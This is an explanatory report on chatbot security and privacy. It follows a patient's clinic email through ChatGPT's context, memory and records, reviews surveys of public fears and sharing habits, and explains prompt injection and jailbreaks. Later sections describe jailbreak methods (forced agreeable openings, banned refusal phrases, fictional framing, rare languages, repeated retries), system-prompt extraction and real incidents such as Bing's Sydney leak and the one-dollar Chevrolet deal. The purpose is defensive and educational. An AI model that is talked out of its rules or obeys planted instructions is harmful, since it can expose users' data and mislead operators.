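# Public worries about chatbot security: manipulation, loss of control and leaked data

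## How a chatbot handles what people tell it

An AI chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a product that converses in ordinary language. It consists of an AI model, which generates the text, and the software, storage and outside services around that model. People use chatbots to draft letters, to ask about symptoms and debts, and increasingly to work inside their email and calendars. These uses have raised security worries that a stranger could trick a chatbot, that it could take actions nobody wanted, or that it could reveal a private conversation to someone else. How justified each worry is depends on where a message goes after a person sends it.

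More than one company may handle a user's message. The *provider* runs the model and receives the messages, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. An *operator* builds its own service on a provider's model, as a shop might do for its help desk. When a customer writes to that help desk, both companies usually receive the message.

### The email from the clinic

Suppose a patient has connected a Gmail account to ChatGPT and asks it to summarize the latest email from a clinic. The email gives a test result and a date for a follow-up visit.

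The request first leaves the phone, because the model runs in a data centre. Many users do not realise this. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) reports that participants misunderstood "local-only processing", a setting that keeps data on the user's device, in three ways.

Software at the data centre then assembles the *context*, all the text available to the model when it produces a reply. The context usually opens with a *system prompt*, the standing instructions that an operator or provider places before the user's messages. After that, the software adds the patient's preferences, some details from past chats, the conversation so far and the new request.

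The model processes this text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and calculates a probability for every token that could come next, written P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ), where x₁ to xₙ are the tokens so far. The software picks one token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation until the reply is complete. These probabilities depend on the model's *weights*, billions of numbers that were set during training and do not change during the conversation.

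The context does not yet contain the email, so the model first outputs a request to search the mailbox. The surrounding software carries out the search with the access the patient granted and adds the email's text to the context. The model then runs again and writes the summary. A model that can use tools in this way to read mail, browse or run code is called an *agent*.

ChatGPT may ask for approval before it reads or changes anything in a connected app. OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT* explains that users can loosen this setting, and for some apps can allow every supported action without further prompts. Eligible users can also create a task that runs whenever a new Gmail message arrives, so an email can enter ChatGPT's context while the user is away.

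### What remains afterwards

After the patient reads the summary and closes the app, the chat stays in the account until the patient deletes it. OpenAI then schedules the chat for permanent deletion within 30 days, according to its *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, unless OpenAI has already separated the chat from the account or must keep it for security or legal reasons. If the patient had uploaded the clinic's letter as a file, ChatGPT might have saved it separately, and deleting the chat would not delete the file.

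ChatGPT also has a memory that carries details from one conversation into later ones. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail among its possible sources, though some sources block new memories. Saved memories are stored separately from the chat history, and deleting a chat does not delete the memories saved from it.

Users rarely ask ChatGPT to save the memories it keeps about them. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memories from the accounts of 80 volunteers and found that users had explicitly requested only 4% of them. OpenAI's stated policy was to leave out sensitive matters such as health unless the user asked, yet 35% of the volunteers had health information in memory. In *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, Zaman and Hoque (2026) studied 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan and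 found that ChatGPT had created over 95% of memories without being asked. They also found that it recorded passing symptoms as lasting traits of the person.

Both teams searched users' messages for words such as "remember" or "save", so they would have missed requests worded differently. They also counted individual entries, which the older form of the feature used, while OpenAI's newer version keeps rewriting a broader summary. Neither limitation much weakens the main finding that the software usually starts a record without the user asking for one.

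A patient who wants to erase the test result therefore has to delete the chat, the memory and any saved file. Disconnecting Gmail doesn't delete any of them. A temporary chat avoids most of this because it creates no memories and doesn't appear in the chat history, although OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

OpenAI may use chats from personal accounts to train its models while a setting called "Improve the model for everyone" is on. It does not train its general models on mail that ChatGPT reads directly from Gmail, except for text the user pastes in, conversations the user submits as feedback, and whatever ChatGPT includes in its response. If the patient has left the setting on, OpenAI may therefore train on ChatGPT's summary of the clinic's email but not on the email itself. Other chatbots differ in the details, but ABC News' *AI chatbots and privacy* (2026)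 describes a broadly similar arrangement for Claude and Gemini, in which the companies store conversations for varying periods and use them for training, and users can limit some of this.

### Who can reach what

The clinic's information can now sit in four places, and different people can get at each.

| Place | What it holds in the clinic example | Who can normally reach it |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The system prompt, the request, the email's text, some remembered details | The model, for the length of the reply; anyone whose text the software adds can influence it |
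| Connected accounts and tools | The whole mailbox, plus any calendar or drive the patient has linked | The patient, the company that runs the account, and the chatbot within its permissions |
| Stored records | Chat history, memories, files, logs | The patient, authorised staff and contractors of the provider, some employers on workplace plans, courts |
| Trained weights | Nothing, unless the provider later trains on the conversation | Every user of the model draws on them, but nobody can look up a record in them |

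A chatbot's context is less private than it looks. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes that simple requests to repeat the conversation extracted more than 60% of system prompts in some tests. An operator that puts confidential material in a system prompt should expect a determined customer to extract it.

When ChatGPT uses an app, it may also send the app's company parts of the conversation, relevant memories, and the user's IP address and approximate location, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*. Google already has the clinic's email, so little changes for this patient. The sharing would matter more if ChatGPT also used a travel or shopping app in the same conversation.

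More people can read stored records than any other form of what users tell a chatbot. OpenAI allows a limited number of staff and contractors to open conversations to investigate abuse or security incidents, answer support requests, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. On eligible Enterprise and Edu plans, authorised administrators at the customer's organisation can also obtain conversation records.

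OpenAI's *Sub-processor list* of July 2026 names outside companies that may handle customers' data. Microsoft, Oracle, Google, Amazon and CoreWeave supply computing, Snowflake provides data warehousing, and TaskUs and Accenture help with customer support and content moderation. Snowflake's entry has an exception for developers with *zero data retention*, which is a provider's promise not to keep messages after answering them. The list covers business and developer products. For ordinary personal chats, OpenAI refers only to trusted service providers, without naming them.

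Users often confuse a chatbot's stored records with its weights. In interviews for *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025), some participants thought a chatbot's memory was a form of continuous training, which would put their secrets into a model that everyone shares. Memory is a stored record that the software copies into the context of the same person's later chats, and it does not train the model. The risk those participants had in mind can arise only if the provider trains on the conversation, and then only through *memorisation*, in which a model stores training text so closely that it can reproduce it. Researchers test for this by planting a *canary*, a unique fake secret, in the training data. If the model later produces the canary, they know where the leak came from. Removing information from weights is also much harder than removing it from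 a database. The exact removal methods that NIST describes require retraining the model, either from the beginning or from an earlier saved version.

### Instructions and data in one stream

The chatbot's context holds the system prompt, the patient's request and the clinic's email as a single sequence of tokens. Nothing in the model's computation ensures that it takes instructions from only one of them. NIST attributes many security weaknesses in chatbot applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data.

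Databases had a related problem called SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into an ordinary field on a web page and the database runs it. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, which guarantee that the database engine treats the contents of the field only as data. NIST compares prompt injection in language models to SQL injection. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, considers the comparison dangerous because it suggests that a similar fix exists. A language model only predicts the next token, so it has no engine that could enforce the boundary between instructions and data. If a recruiter asks a model to score a CV in which the candidate has hidden an instruction to approve the application, the model may follow it. David C doubts that anyone will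 ever fix this flaw completely and advises developers to limit what a model can do if an attack succeeds.

Providers put special markers around each stretch of text to label its role, such as system, user or tool output. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) also describes a "chain of command", which gives different levels of authority to instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. But these markers and rankings work only to the extent that the model has been trained to follow them.

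Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, measured how strongly the markers affect a model's internal activity. They wrapped the same passages of web text in five role markers and trained a classifier to tell, from that activity alone, which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were identical, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers. They then applied it to a short conversation about gardening in gpt-oss-20b, a model whose weights OpenAI has published. Passages of the model's own reasoning scored an average of 85% as "reasoning" with the correct markers, 83% with every marker removed, and 85% when the researchers labelled the whole conversation as user text.

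The way the passage sounded had outweighed its label. Ye and colleagues found the same pattern beyond this one gardening chat, in tests of several models with text written in the style of a user. In one model, such text scored 88% as "user" even when it was marked as tool output. A model may therefore internally represent a sentence in an email that sounds like a patient's request much as it represents the patient's own words.

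### Names for what can go wrong

In a *jailbreak*, a user gets a model to do what its rules forbid. In *prompt injection*, an outsider plants text in an email, file or web page that the model then follows as an instruction, and the user is often the victim. For both, researchers report an *attack success rate*, the share of test attempts that achieve the attacker's aim.

Definitions of "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" vary, so figures from different authors may not measure the same thing. NIST calls planted instructions "indirect prompt injection" and uses "direct prompt injection" for users' attempts to override the system prompt. OWASP's *LLM01*, an entry in a widely used list of software vulnerabilities, equated direct injection with jailbreaking. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, count any attempt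 to get past a chatbot's built-in limits as jailbreaking, including pushing back at a refusal out of curiosity.

*Exfiltration* means sending private data to someone who should not have it. *Data exposure* means that outsiders can reach private data, whether or not anyone takes it. If a company puts a database of chats online without a password, the data is exposed immediately, even if no outsider ever finds it.

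Information can also reach the wrong recipient without an attacker or an open database. The theory of *contextual integrity*, developed by the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, holds that privacy is preserved when information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone shared it. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, set out the five features that define a flow: the type of data, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the "transmission principle", or the terms on which the data moves. When a clinic emails a patient a test result, that principle is medical confidentiality. If ChatGPT then fetches the email, the data and the patient are the same, but the recipient is now a technology company, and its terms of service govern what happens next. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) points out that HIPAA, the US health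 privacy law, does not protect chatbot conversations and that courts can subpoena them. OpenAI sells a healthcare version with contracts under that law, but a patient with a personal account is not using it.

### Matching the fears to the places

People fear that someone will trick a chatbot, which requires getting words into its context. A user can do this by typing, and an outsider can do it when the software fetches a web page or an email. How much harm this can do depends on the accounts the chatbot is connected to. A planted sentence that only spoils a summary in one chatbot could cause another, with permission to send mail, to forward the test result to a stranger.

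The fear that a chatbot will act on its own applies to chatbots that can use accounts and tools. Such a chatbot can do damage even without an attacker, for instance by misreading a vague request, but only within the permissions the user granted. A chatbot without this access can still produce wrong or harmful text, but it cannot delete a file or send a message.

People fear that a chatbot will pass on what they tell it, and this can happen from any of the four places. An agent can send out text from its context or from a mailbox, a provider can leave its records open, and a model can reproduce what it memorised in training. Stored records deserve more of this worry than they tend to get, because they can hold the whole conversation, tied to an account, as soon as the user sends it. The weights can hold a piece of it only if the provider trains on it.

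## What people say they fear, and what they share anyway

Most Americans expect AI to make their personal information less secure. In February, Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) asked 5,119 US adults how the increased use of AI would affect the security of that information. They report in *Americans and AI 2026* that 71% expected it to become less secure, 3% expected it to become more secure, 10% expected little difference and 16% were not sure. The team works at Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation whose standing panel represents the country's adults. People could answer "more secure" or "not sure", so slanted wording probably had little effect on the result.

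The question was about AI in general, though, so respondents may have had scam calls or face recognition in mind rather than ChatGPT. They were also making a prediction, so they could give a pessimistic answer without having lost anything themselves.

The same team's *Why don't people use chatbots?* (2026) covers the 51% of adults who never use them. The researchers offered these non-users five possible reasons, and 54% called concern about how their personal information will be used a major one. More cited lack of interest as a major reason (60%), and fewer cited distrust of chatbots' accuracy (45%). The privacy group makes up about 28% of all adults (0.54 × 0.51). They could name several major reasons, so not all of them would start using chatbots if the privacy worry went away. Two thirds of non-users thought they were unlikely to start within a year.

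Many people who worry about chatbots use them anyway. In the American figures, 71% of adults expect AI to make their information less secure, and 49% use chatbots. Even if every non-user held this view, they would make up only 51% of adults, so the other 20 percentage points must be users. That means at least two in five users expect AI to make their information less secure, and the true share is probably a good deal higher.

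The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) wrote to a random sample of addresses between November 2025 and March 2026 and kept the answers of 30,698 people aged 16 and over. From a list of possible risks of AI, 69% chose privacy and security. Only inaccurate information ranked higher, at 74%, and just 3% had no concerns. People outside the sample could not volunteer, but about one in five adults at the sampled addresses replied, so the results could be off if those who didn't reply think differently.

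Among Britons who had not used generative AI in the previous three months, 33% gave worry about privacy or security as a reason, well below the American 54%. The surveys asked the question differently, so the gap is not good evidence that Britons worry less. The American researchers had people rate each reason separately, while DSIT let them pick any number from a list, and people usually tick fewer items on a list than they would agree to one by one. DSIT also put this question only to those who answered online, and its non-users include people who had tried a chatbot and stopped.

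DSIT also asked which organisations people trust to keep personal data safe. Three quarters had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in banks, and 73% had as much in the National Health Service. The figure was 35% for big technology companies, about half the NHS figure, and 18% for social media companies. Several of the best-known chatbots come from big technology companies, so many Britons who type a symptom into a chatbot are giving it to one of these less trusted organisations.

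### Worry in 47 countries

The widest survey comes from the University of Melbourne and the consulting firm KPMG. For *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) surveyed 48,340 people in 47 countries, about a thousand in each, between November 2024 and January 2025. They asked people how concerned they were about a list of bad outcomes from AI, and whether they had experienced or observed each one. Four of the outcomes relate to chatbot security.

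| Outcome | Concerned | Experienced or observed |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity risks, such as hacking or malware | 85% | 44% |
| Loss of privacy or intellectual property | 82% | 41% |
| Manipulation or harmful use | 81% | 40% |
| System failure | 79% | 46% |

Both columns use broad definitions. On the five-step scale, "concerned" begins at "to a moderate extent", so the 85% includes moderately worried people as well as very worried ones. The second column is broader still, because someone who has only watched a news report about a hacked company has arguably "observed" a cybersecurity problem and may answer yes, just as a victim would. The figures are not evidence that AI has manipulated 40% of the world's adults, or that 41% have lost private data to it. They also combine answers about AI in general with answers about AI in healthcare and hiring.

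In the survey, 57% of people in emerging economies trusted AI, compared with 39% in advanced ones, but the two groups were almost equally concerned about its risks (78% and 79%). So people can trust AI and still worry about it. The team had also surveyed 17 of the countries in late 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Over the next two years, concern rose in nine of them and fell in none. In the Netherlands it rose from 67% to 85%. People's use of AI at work grew across the 17 countries over the same period.

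KPMG helped pay for the study, and it sells advice on managing AI, a business that benefits when the public is worried. The university team ran the research independently, published its scales and asked about benefits as well as harms, so readers can see how it arrived at the high numbers and discount them accordingly.

### How a poll reaches 90%

Malwarebytes, a company that sells security software, put concern about AI and personal data at 90%. It got there by polling its own followers, who chose to follow a security company and then chose to answer. Pollsters call this self-selection, and the size of its effect is easy to work out. Let p be the share of a population that is worried, and suppose that a worried person is k times as likely to answer the poll as an unworried one. The share of worried people among the answers is then

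pk / (pk + 1 − p).

If p is 71%, the American figure, and worried people are four times as likely to respond, the poll result is 91%. This can happen even if every respondent answers honestly. A larger sample would not help, because the additional responses would have the same bias.

For *From Awareness to Practice*, Gumusel, Yan and Otenen surveyed 267 American chatbot users, recruited through LinkedIn, X and Reddit, and later through friends and colleagues. They found that few users read privacy policies closely, that concern was moderate, and that people were reluctant to share card and social security numbers. Those patterns may well hold more widely, but the exact percentages shouldn't be applied beyond this sample.

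Wording can also distort a poll's results. A pollster who asks, "How worried are you that AI companies could expose your private conversations?" introduces a danger that respondents may never have considered and implies that some worry is warranted. F-Secure and DuckDuckGo, which have also published polls on AI, sell security or privacy products, so they have a commercial reason to prefer a question like that. This doesn't make their results wrong, but it does make the exact wording and the way they found their respondents the first things to check.

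Even a careful survey's results can be reported in different ways. Of the American non-users, 54% gave privacy as a major reason and 24% as a minor one, for a total of 79% because of rounding. The same answers could support the headline "Privacy fears keep 79% of non-users away" or "28% of adults avoid chatbots largely over privacy".

### Four fears behind one answer

A person who expects AI to make personal information "less secure" might be thinking of at least four things. The provider could use the conversation for its own purposes, such as training. A criminal could break into the provider's records. Another user could see the conversation by mistake. An outsider could plant instructions that make the chatbot act against its user's interests. It matters which one people mean, because a privacy setting helps with the first but not the last.

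The large surveys don't separate fears about security from other worries. DSIT combined privacy and security in one category. Gillespie and colleagues grouped loss of privacy with loss of intellectual property, which would cover a novelist whose books went into training data, and grouped manipulation with every other "harmful use". Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users about how their information "will be used". That sounds like a question about companies, but someone afraid of fraud could reasonably say yes to it.

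One British survey did ask people why they were worried. *Consumer concerns about how businesses handle their data and use AI*, from the consumer organisation Which?, reports that 72% of respondents in May 2026 worried about the security of the data they share. The most common reason was fear that someone would hack it and use it to scam them. The question was about businesses in general, so the answers may not apply to chatbots. But the figure is very close to the American 71% for AI, so some of what surveys record as fear of AI may be an older fear of data theft.

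Cao, Laabadli and colleagues (2026) found a different fear when they interviewed 21 American chatbot users in the summer of 2025 for *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes*. Some participants raised privacy before the interviewers mentioned it, and they worried mostly about the chatbot company and its partners. One wondered who sees a prompt, who analyses it, and what a powerful AI could work out from it. About half wanted to know who could access their conversations. The sample is too small to show how common this fear is, but it suggests that users who think about their own chats may worry less about hackers than about the company that runs the chatbot.

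None of the percentages above comes from a question about prompt injection, but Grosse and Ebert asked about behaviour that makes such an attack possible. In June and July 2024 they screened a sample of 3,270 British adults, representative by age, sex and ethnicity, and kept 906 people who used a chatbot at least weekly. Of those who used one at work, 39% had given it material created by somebody else, 24% had connected it to another program such as a calendar or email, and 12% had done both. In leisure time the figures were 35%, 16% and 8%.

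Doing both lets planted text reach a person's accounts. The 12% measures the opportunity for attacks, not actual harm, since nearly all the documents people upload are harmless. The figure also dates from mid-2024, when linking an account to a chatbot took more effort than it does now.

Surveys are equally vague about the fear that a chatbot will act on its own. The closest item in the 47-country study is "system failure", which would cover both a temporary outage and an agent that deletes the wrong files.

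### What users tell chatbots

In a late June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, a quarter used chatbots to diagnose symptoms, and similar shares used them to understand a doctor's diagnosis or a lab result (Pew Research Center, *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, 2026). Among people who use chatbots for health, 29% would be extremely or very comfortable sharing personal health information with a chatbot, 42% would be somewhat comfortable, and 26% would be not too or not at all comfortable (Pew Research Center, *Mixed comfort levels sharing personal health information with chatbots*).

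The quarter who were uncomfortable with sharing are not necessarily contradicting themselves, because a person can ask what a high potassium reading means without saying whose it is. The researchers asked how people would feel about sharing, not what they had typed. The figures also exclude people who were too uneasy to consult a chatbot about their health at all.

Tran and colleagues recorded both the attitudes and the habits of 300 American ChatGPT users. Of these, 82% classed chatbot conversations as sensitive or highly sensitive. Participants rated them more sensitive than the contents of email but less sensitive than phone calls and text messages. Yet 47% had discussed health or wellness with ChatGPT, 35% their finances and 27% their mental health. On average, they leaned towards disagreeing that their chats would stay private, scoring 40 on a scale where 0 is strong disagreement, 50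 is neutral and 100 is strong agreement.

People do hold some things back. Over 92% of the weekly users in Britain who used a chatbot at work said they had never given it a password, bank account number or passport number. Grosse and Ebert also asked how often people removed sensitive details, for instance by changing a name, before sending a message.

| Habit | At work | In leisure time |
|---|---|---|
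| Does not use the chatbot with sensitive information | 29% | 37% |
| Always removes sensitive details | 22% | 13% |
| Sometimes or rarely removes them | 30% | 25% |
| Never removes them | 19% | 26% |

These are people's own reports, and they probably understate how much sensitive information people share. Grosse and Ebert point out that someone who types "I'm suffering from depression, what can I do?" may not realise that the question is itself sensitive information. That person could sincerely say they never share any.

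People may also share information that belongs to someone else. In the 47-country survey, Gillespie and colleagues found that almost half of employees admitted to using AI against their employer's policies and to uploading sensitive company information, such as sales or customer records, to public AI tools. An employee who would never type in their own card number may paste in a customer spreadsheet without much thought. The customers bear the risk, but a survey of chatbot users would not record their objections.

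Ordinary users also do some of the tricking that the public fears. Of the 906 weekly users, 231 (about a quarter) had tried at least once to make a chatbot produce something it had refused. They make up 28% of those who answered the question and about two thirds of those who had met a refusal. They were about equally likely to do it for entertainment, out of curiosity about the chatbot's limits, or to get a particular piece of information. One participant was writing a book with a gory scene, and another was sure that the chatbot had misunderstood a harmless request. It makes little sense to count such people as attackers, but a company whose chatbot can look up payroll data still has to plan for them.

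### What they refuse to hand over

A chatbot becomes more useful as it gains access to more of a person's life. Tran and colleagues asked participants whether they would give a chatbot their data in return for more personal answers, and then whether they would do so for a premium subscription worth $200 a month. The table shows average agreement on the same scale, where 50 is neutral.

| Data | For more personal answers | For the $200 subscription |
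|---|---|---|
| Chatbot history | 63 | 61 |
| Search history | 35 | 37 |
| Device | 21 | 27 |
| Email | 17 | 25 |

The abstract's claim that participants "uniformly rejected" such offers is too strong. Answers about email varied widely, with a standard deviation of 32 points, so some participants must have been willing, though an average of 25 does not mean that 25% would accept. The typical answer was still no, even at a price many times what most people would pay for software. Participants would give up only their chatbot history, which the chatbot's provider already had.

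Behaviour in Britain fits this. In mid-2024, about 6% of weekly users had connected a chatbot to their email, both at work and in leisure time. That share may have risen as providers have built such connections into their products. Someone who rejects email access in general might still allow it when a chatbot offers to find a lost booking.

Tran and colleagues then studied what would make sharing acceptable. Each participant rated 30 short scenarios in which someone else received their ChatGPT conversations. The recipient might be a hospital, an insurer, a government agency or a technology company, in the United States, the European Union or China. The scenarios also varied in their purpose, the subject of the chats and the safeguards. Contextual integrity, the theory behind the study, implies that the recipient should matter a great deal.

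It made no detectable difference, and neither did the purpose, the country or the subject of the conversation. Participants responded only to the terms of the transfer. They rated its appropriateness about 4 points out of 100 lower when nobody had told them about the collection than when they had been asked for consent beforehand. Leaving identifying details in lowered the rating by another 2 points, and skipping anonymisation by about 1.

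These effects are small, and the starting point was low. Even when a hospital asked for consent, anonymised the chats and removed identifying details, the estimated rating was only 41, on the disapproving side of neutral. Tran and colleagues conclude that people put procedural safeguards ahead of the trustworthiness of the recipient. A simpler reading is that people dislike anyone else having their chats, and safeguards reduce the dislike slightly. The design may have hidden finer distinctions, because thirty nearly identical paragraphs are tiring to read, and participants were told only that someone had asked for their consent, not that they had given it.

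### Why worried people share

A common explanation is resignation, but it fits only some of the findings. People who assume that companies will get their data whatever they do, and so stop guarding it, would doubt that chats stay private and would readily give up chat history that the provider already holds. Resignation doesn't explain the refusals, because someone who had truly given up would take the $200 subscription and hand over the email account. At least some of the time, many of the British users also changed the names in a message before sending it, which a resigned person wouldn't bother to do.

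Ignorance is a better supported explanation, at least for why people leave their settings alone. In the British sample, 54% did not know whether providers could use their conversations to improve a model, and another 10% believed that providers did not. Only 14% knew that they could opt out, and people who don't know about that option can't use it. These figures don't show how much training puts any one person's secrets at risk. Ignorance also cannot explain why someone who tells a researcher that chats are sensitive and probably not private would then discuss a debt with ChatGPT.

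People may share information despite their worries because they think the benefits outweigh the risks. Pew Research Center found that nearly all of those who used chatbots for health considered the information at least somewhat helpful. People also seem to weigh the risks when deciding what to share. They tend to provide blood test results, which a chatbot needs in order to interpret them, but withhold passwords, which it doesn't need. This explanation fits more of the evidence than resignation or ignorance does. But most users know little about how long a provider keeps a conversation or who can read it, which makes the risks hard to judge.

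People also disclose more for reasons unrelated to benefit or risk. Almost all the people Cao and colleagues interviewed said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and most took no steps to protect themselves in those conversations. Nearly all regarded the chatbot's sympathy as programmed, and for some that made confession easier, since a program could not embarrass them. A few assumed that the makers of an empathic chatbot would take better care of their data. A warm tone is no evidence of that, because a company can store data the same way whatever tone its chatbot uses.

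One man in the study named privacy as his biggest concern about such conversations, but he also described telling ChatGPT about bad days at work and a difficult client. He knew about the risk but wanted encouragement at the time, and his account shows how someone can be sincerely worried and still confide. Cao and colleagues recruited only people who had already found a chatbot empathic and had no comparison group using a colder one, so the study can't establish how much difference tone makes.

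Grosse and Ebert checked more directly whether worried people behave differently. At work, answers to one of their questions about concern predicted which users edited their messages most consistently. They found no such link in leisure time. Concern also did not predict who connected a chatbot to other programs at work; the only factor that did was whether the employer allowed chatbots. A worried employee may therefore take more care over the wording of a message than over giving the chatbot access to a whole mailbox, which could expose far more.

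People who worry about privacy may still share personal details with chatbots because their attention is on the task. Nezhad, Castro and Arroyo (2026), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Reasoning and Behaviors During Chatbot Use*, watched ten computer science students do everyday tasks, such as drafting emails and summarising documents, on a simulated version of ChatGPT. The researchers had planted names, addresses and social security numbers in the material, and did not tell the students that the study was about privacy. In the first session, the students concentrated on the tasks and showed little concern for what they were sending. In the second, a panel appeared whenever a message contained such details, with options to delete them, replace them with fake ones or make them vaguer. The students then began to protect information, sometimes including items that the panel had not flagged.

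These students were better placed than most people to understand where a message goes, so lack of knowledge probably doesn't explain their earlier carelessness. The evidence is limited because there were only ten students, the details belonged to invented people, and the panel always came in the second session, after the students had had some practice. But they took more care when they were reminded at the moment of sending, and an ordinary chatbot gives no such reminder.

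## How users talk a chatbot out of its rules

A customer who is careful about what they tell a shop's chatbot still depends on how it responds to other users. Some of those users will try to jailbreak it, and about a quarter of regular chatbot users in Britain have tried to jailbreak a chatbot. Whether they can obtain the customer's details depends mostly on how the shop has connected the model to its records.

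### Why a refusal can fail

A chatbot's refusal is only a likely reply. The model tends to refuse when training has made the opening words of a refusal more probable than the opening words of an answer. A story from the user can therefore change the reply, though it couldn't change the result of a password check.

A model acquires most of its knowledge and abilities in *pretraining*, when it learns to predict an enormous body of text. The provider then trains it on examples and ratings of good replies, including refusals of harmful requests. This safety training makes the model likely to refuse requests that resemble the examples, but it leaves most of the underlying knowledge in the model.

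Chatbot software usually picks tokens partly at random, so it may refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time. If a model gave a forbidden answer to 1% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, a user who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, and a provider may close the account well before the hundredth, but a model with a low failure rate can still fail to stop a persistent user.

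*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations for these failures that researchers still use. The first is *competing objectives*. Providers train a model both to follow instructions and to be safe, and a user can set one aim against the other. In one kind of attack, the user tells the model to begin its reply with a cheerful agreement. This instruction looks harmless, and training has penalised the model for refusing harmless instructions, so it tends to comply. A refusal is then unlikely, because text that begins by agreeing seldom goes on to decline. Other attacks forbid the usual phrases of refusal, or present the request as research, teaching or fiction.

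The second cause is *mismatched generalisation*, which arises because pretraining covers far more than safety training does. A model may understand a rare language, a simple code or an odd file format but have seen few examples of refusals in it. The model may then answer a request in that form that it refuses in plain English. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) found support for this idea by combining techniques that a model's defences could handle individually. Each combination took the request further from anything in the safety training.

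Neither cause fully predicts which attacks will work. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the pair as a prominent hypothesis and describes the specific reasons for many failures as poorly understood. A provider can still narrow the mismatch by adding more varied examples to safety training. The conflict between helpfulness and safety is harder to remove, because a model that refused every suspicious question would also refuse a nurse asking about overdoses.

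Some providers therefore add *classifiers*, separate AI systems that detect and block dangerous requests and replies. Anthropic uses them to limit cybersecurity misuse of its Claude Fable 5 model. A user who has persuaded the model to break its rules still has to get past the classifier. But classifiers are also trained systems that make mistakes, and they check only for the kinds of harm their makers chose.

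### What a successful jailbreak can reach

A jailbreak changes what the model writes but doesn't give the user a login to the provider's computers. Through it, the user can get at only the text in the model's context, the tools the operator has connected and whatever information is stored in the model's weights.

The system prompt is the easiest of these to get, as NIST's extraction figures suggested. Its exposure can embarrass a company and occasionally inform the public. In October, *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported on instructions that WhatsApp's users had good reason to want to see. But a system prompt normally contains no one's messages, so leaking it endangers customers only if an operator has put something like a password or a customer list in it.

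A jailbreak can make a model reveal knowledge in its weights that the provider trained it to withhold, such as how to attack a computer network. It may occasionally also make the model reproduce memorised training text, which is a separate problem with its own evidence.

A jailbreak alone does not give a user access to other people's conversations, because the software adds only the current user's records to the context. If a jailbroken chatbot prints what looks like a stranger's chat, the model has most likely made it up. However, a jailbreak could expose real conversations if the operator has given the chatbot a tool that can search every customer's messages.

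### One shop, two designs

Suppose a shoe shop's chatbot can look up orders. Ann's order, number 5120, contains her name, her address and what she bought. Ben has an account at the same shop and wants her address.

In the first design, the shop's software checks identity. Ben has to log in before he can ask about orders. Whenever the model requests an order, the software compares the order's owner with the account that is logged in and releases the record only if

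owner(order) = account(login).

In the second design, the lookup tool returns any order whose number the model supplies. The operator instructs the model in the system prompt to ask for a name and postcode, and check them against the order, before it discusses anything. This works with most customers. Ben, however, claims to be a courier with a damaged label, then an engineer testing the system, and eventually one of his stories works.

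| What happens | Software checks identity | System prompt tells the model to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ben's story succeeds | The model requests order 5120 | The model requests order 5120 |
| The software responds | It finds that the order isn't Ben's and returns an error | It returns the whole order |
| The context now holds | Ben's messages and an error | Ann's name, address and purchases |
| The reply can contain | A refusal, or an invented address | Ann's real address |

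Ben manipulated the model equally well in both designs. In the first, he gained nothing, because the model can't reveal a record that never entered its context. In the second, Ann's address is in the context even if the model refuses at first, so Ben can keep trying to get the model to reveal it. If the shop numbers its orders in sequence, he can go on to 5121 and 5122, or write a program to do it.

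A model that followed the rule in 99% of attempts would do well in most jailbreak tests. It would still be a bad identity check, because someone who fails can try again.

The first design works only if the software takes Ben's identity from the login, never from the model. If the model fills in the customer's account number as part of its request, Ben can persuade it to enter Ann's, and the comparison will pass. Software would still run the check, but the result would depend on the model's judgement.

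Even a correct check doesn't stop Ben from making the chatbot swear, misstate the returns policy or print its system prompt. These are problems for the shop, and the best-known early cases involved them.

### What people have got out of real bots

In February 2023, a Stanford student, Kevin Liu, got Microsoft's new Bing chatbot to print its system prompt. The prompt included the chatbot's internal codename, Sydney, and a rule against disclosing it. The leak exposed Microsoft's instructions but no user data.

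In December 2023, Chris Bakke, a technology entrepreneur, talked the chatbot of a Chevrolet dealer in Watsonville, California, into accepting an offer of one dollar for a new Tahoe and calling the deal binding. The dealer took the chatbot down and didn't hand over the car. In January 2024, Ashley Beauchamp, a musician in London who couldn't get help with a missing parcel, got the delivery company DPD's chatbot to swear and write a poem about how useless DPD was. DPD switched off the AI part of the service. People mocked both companies, but neither chatbot gave out a customer's details.

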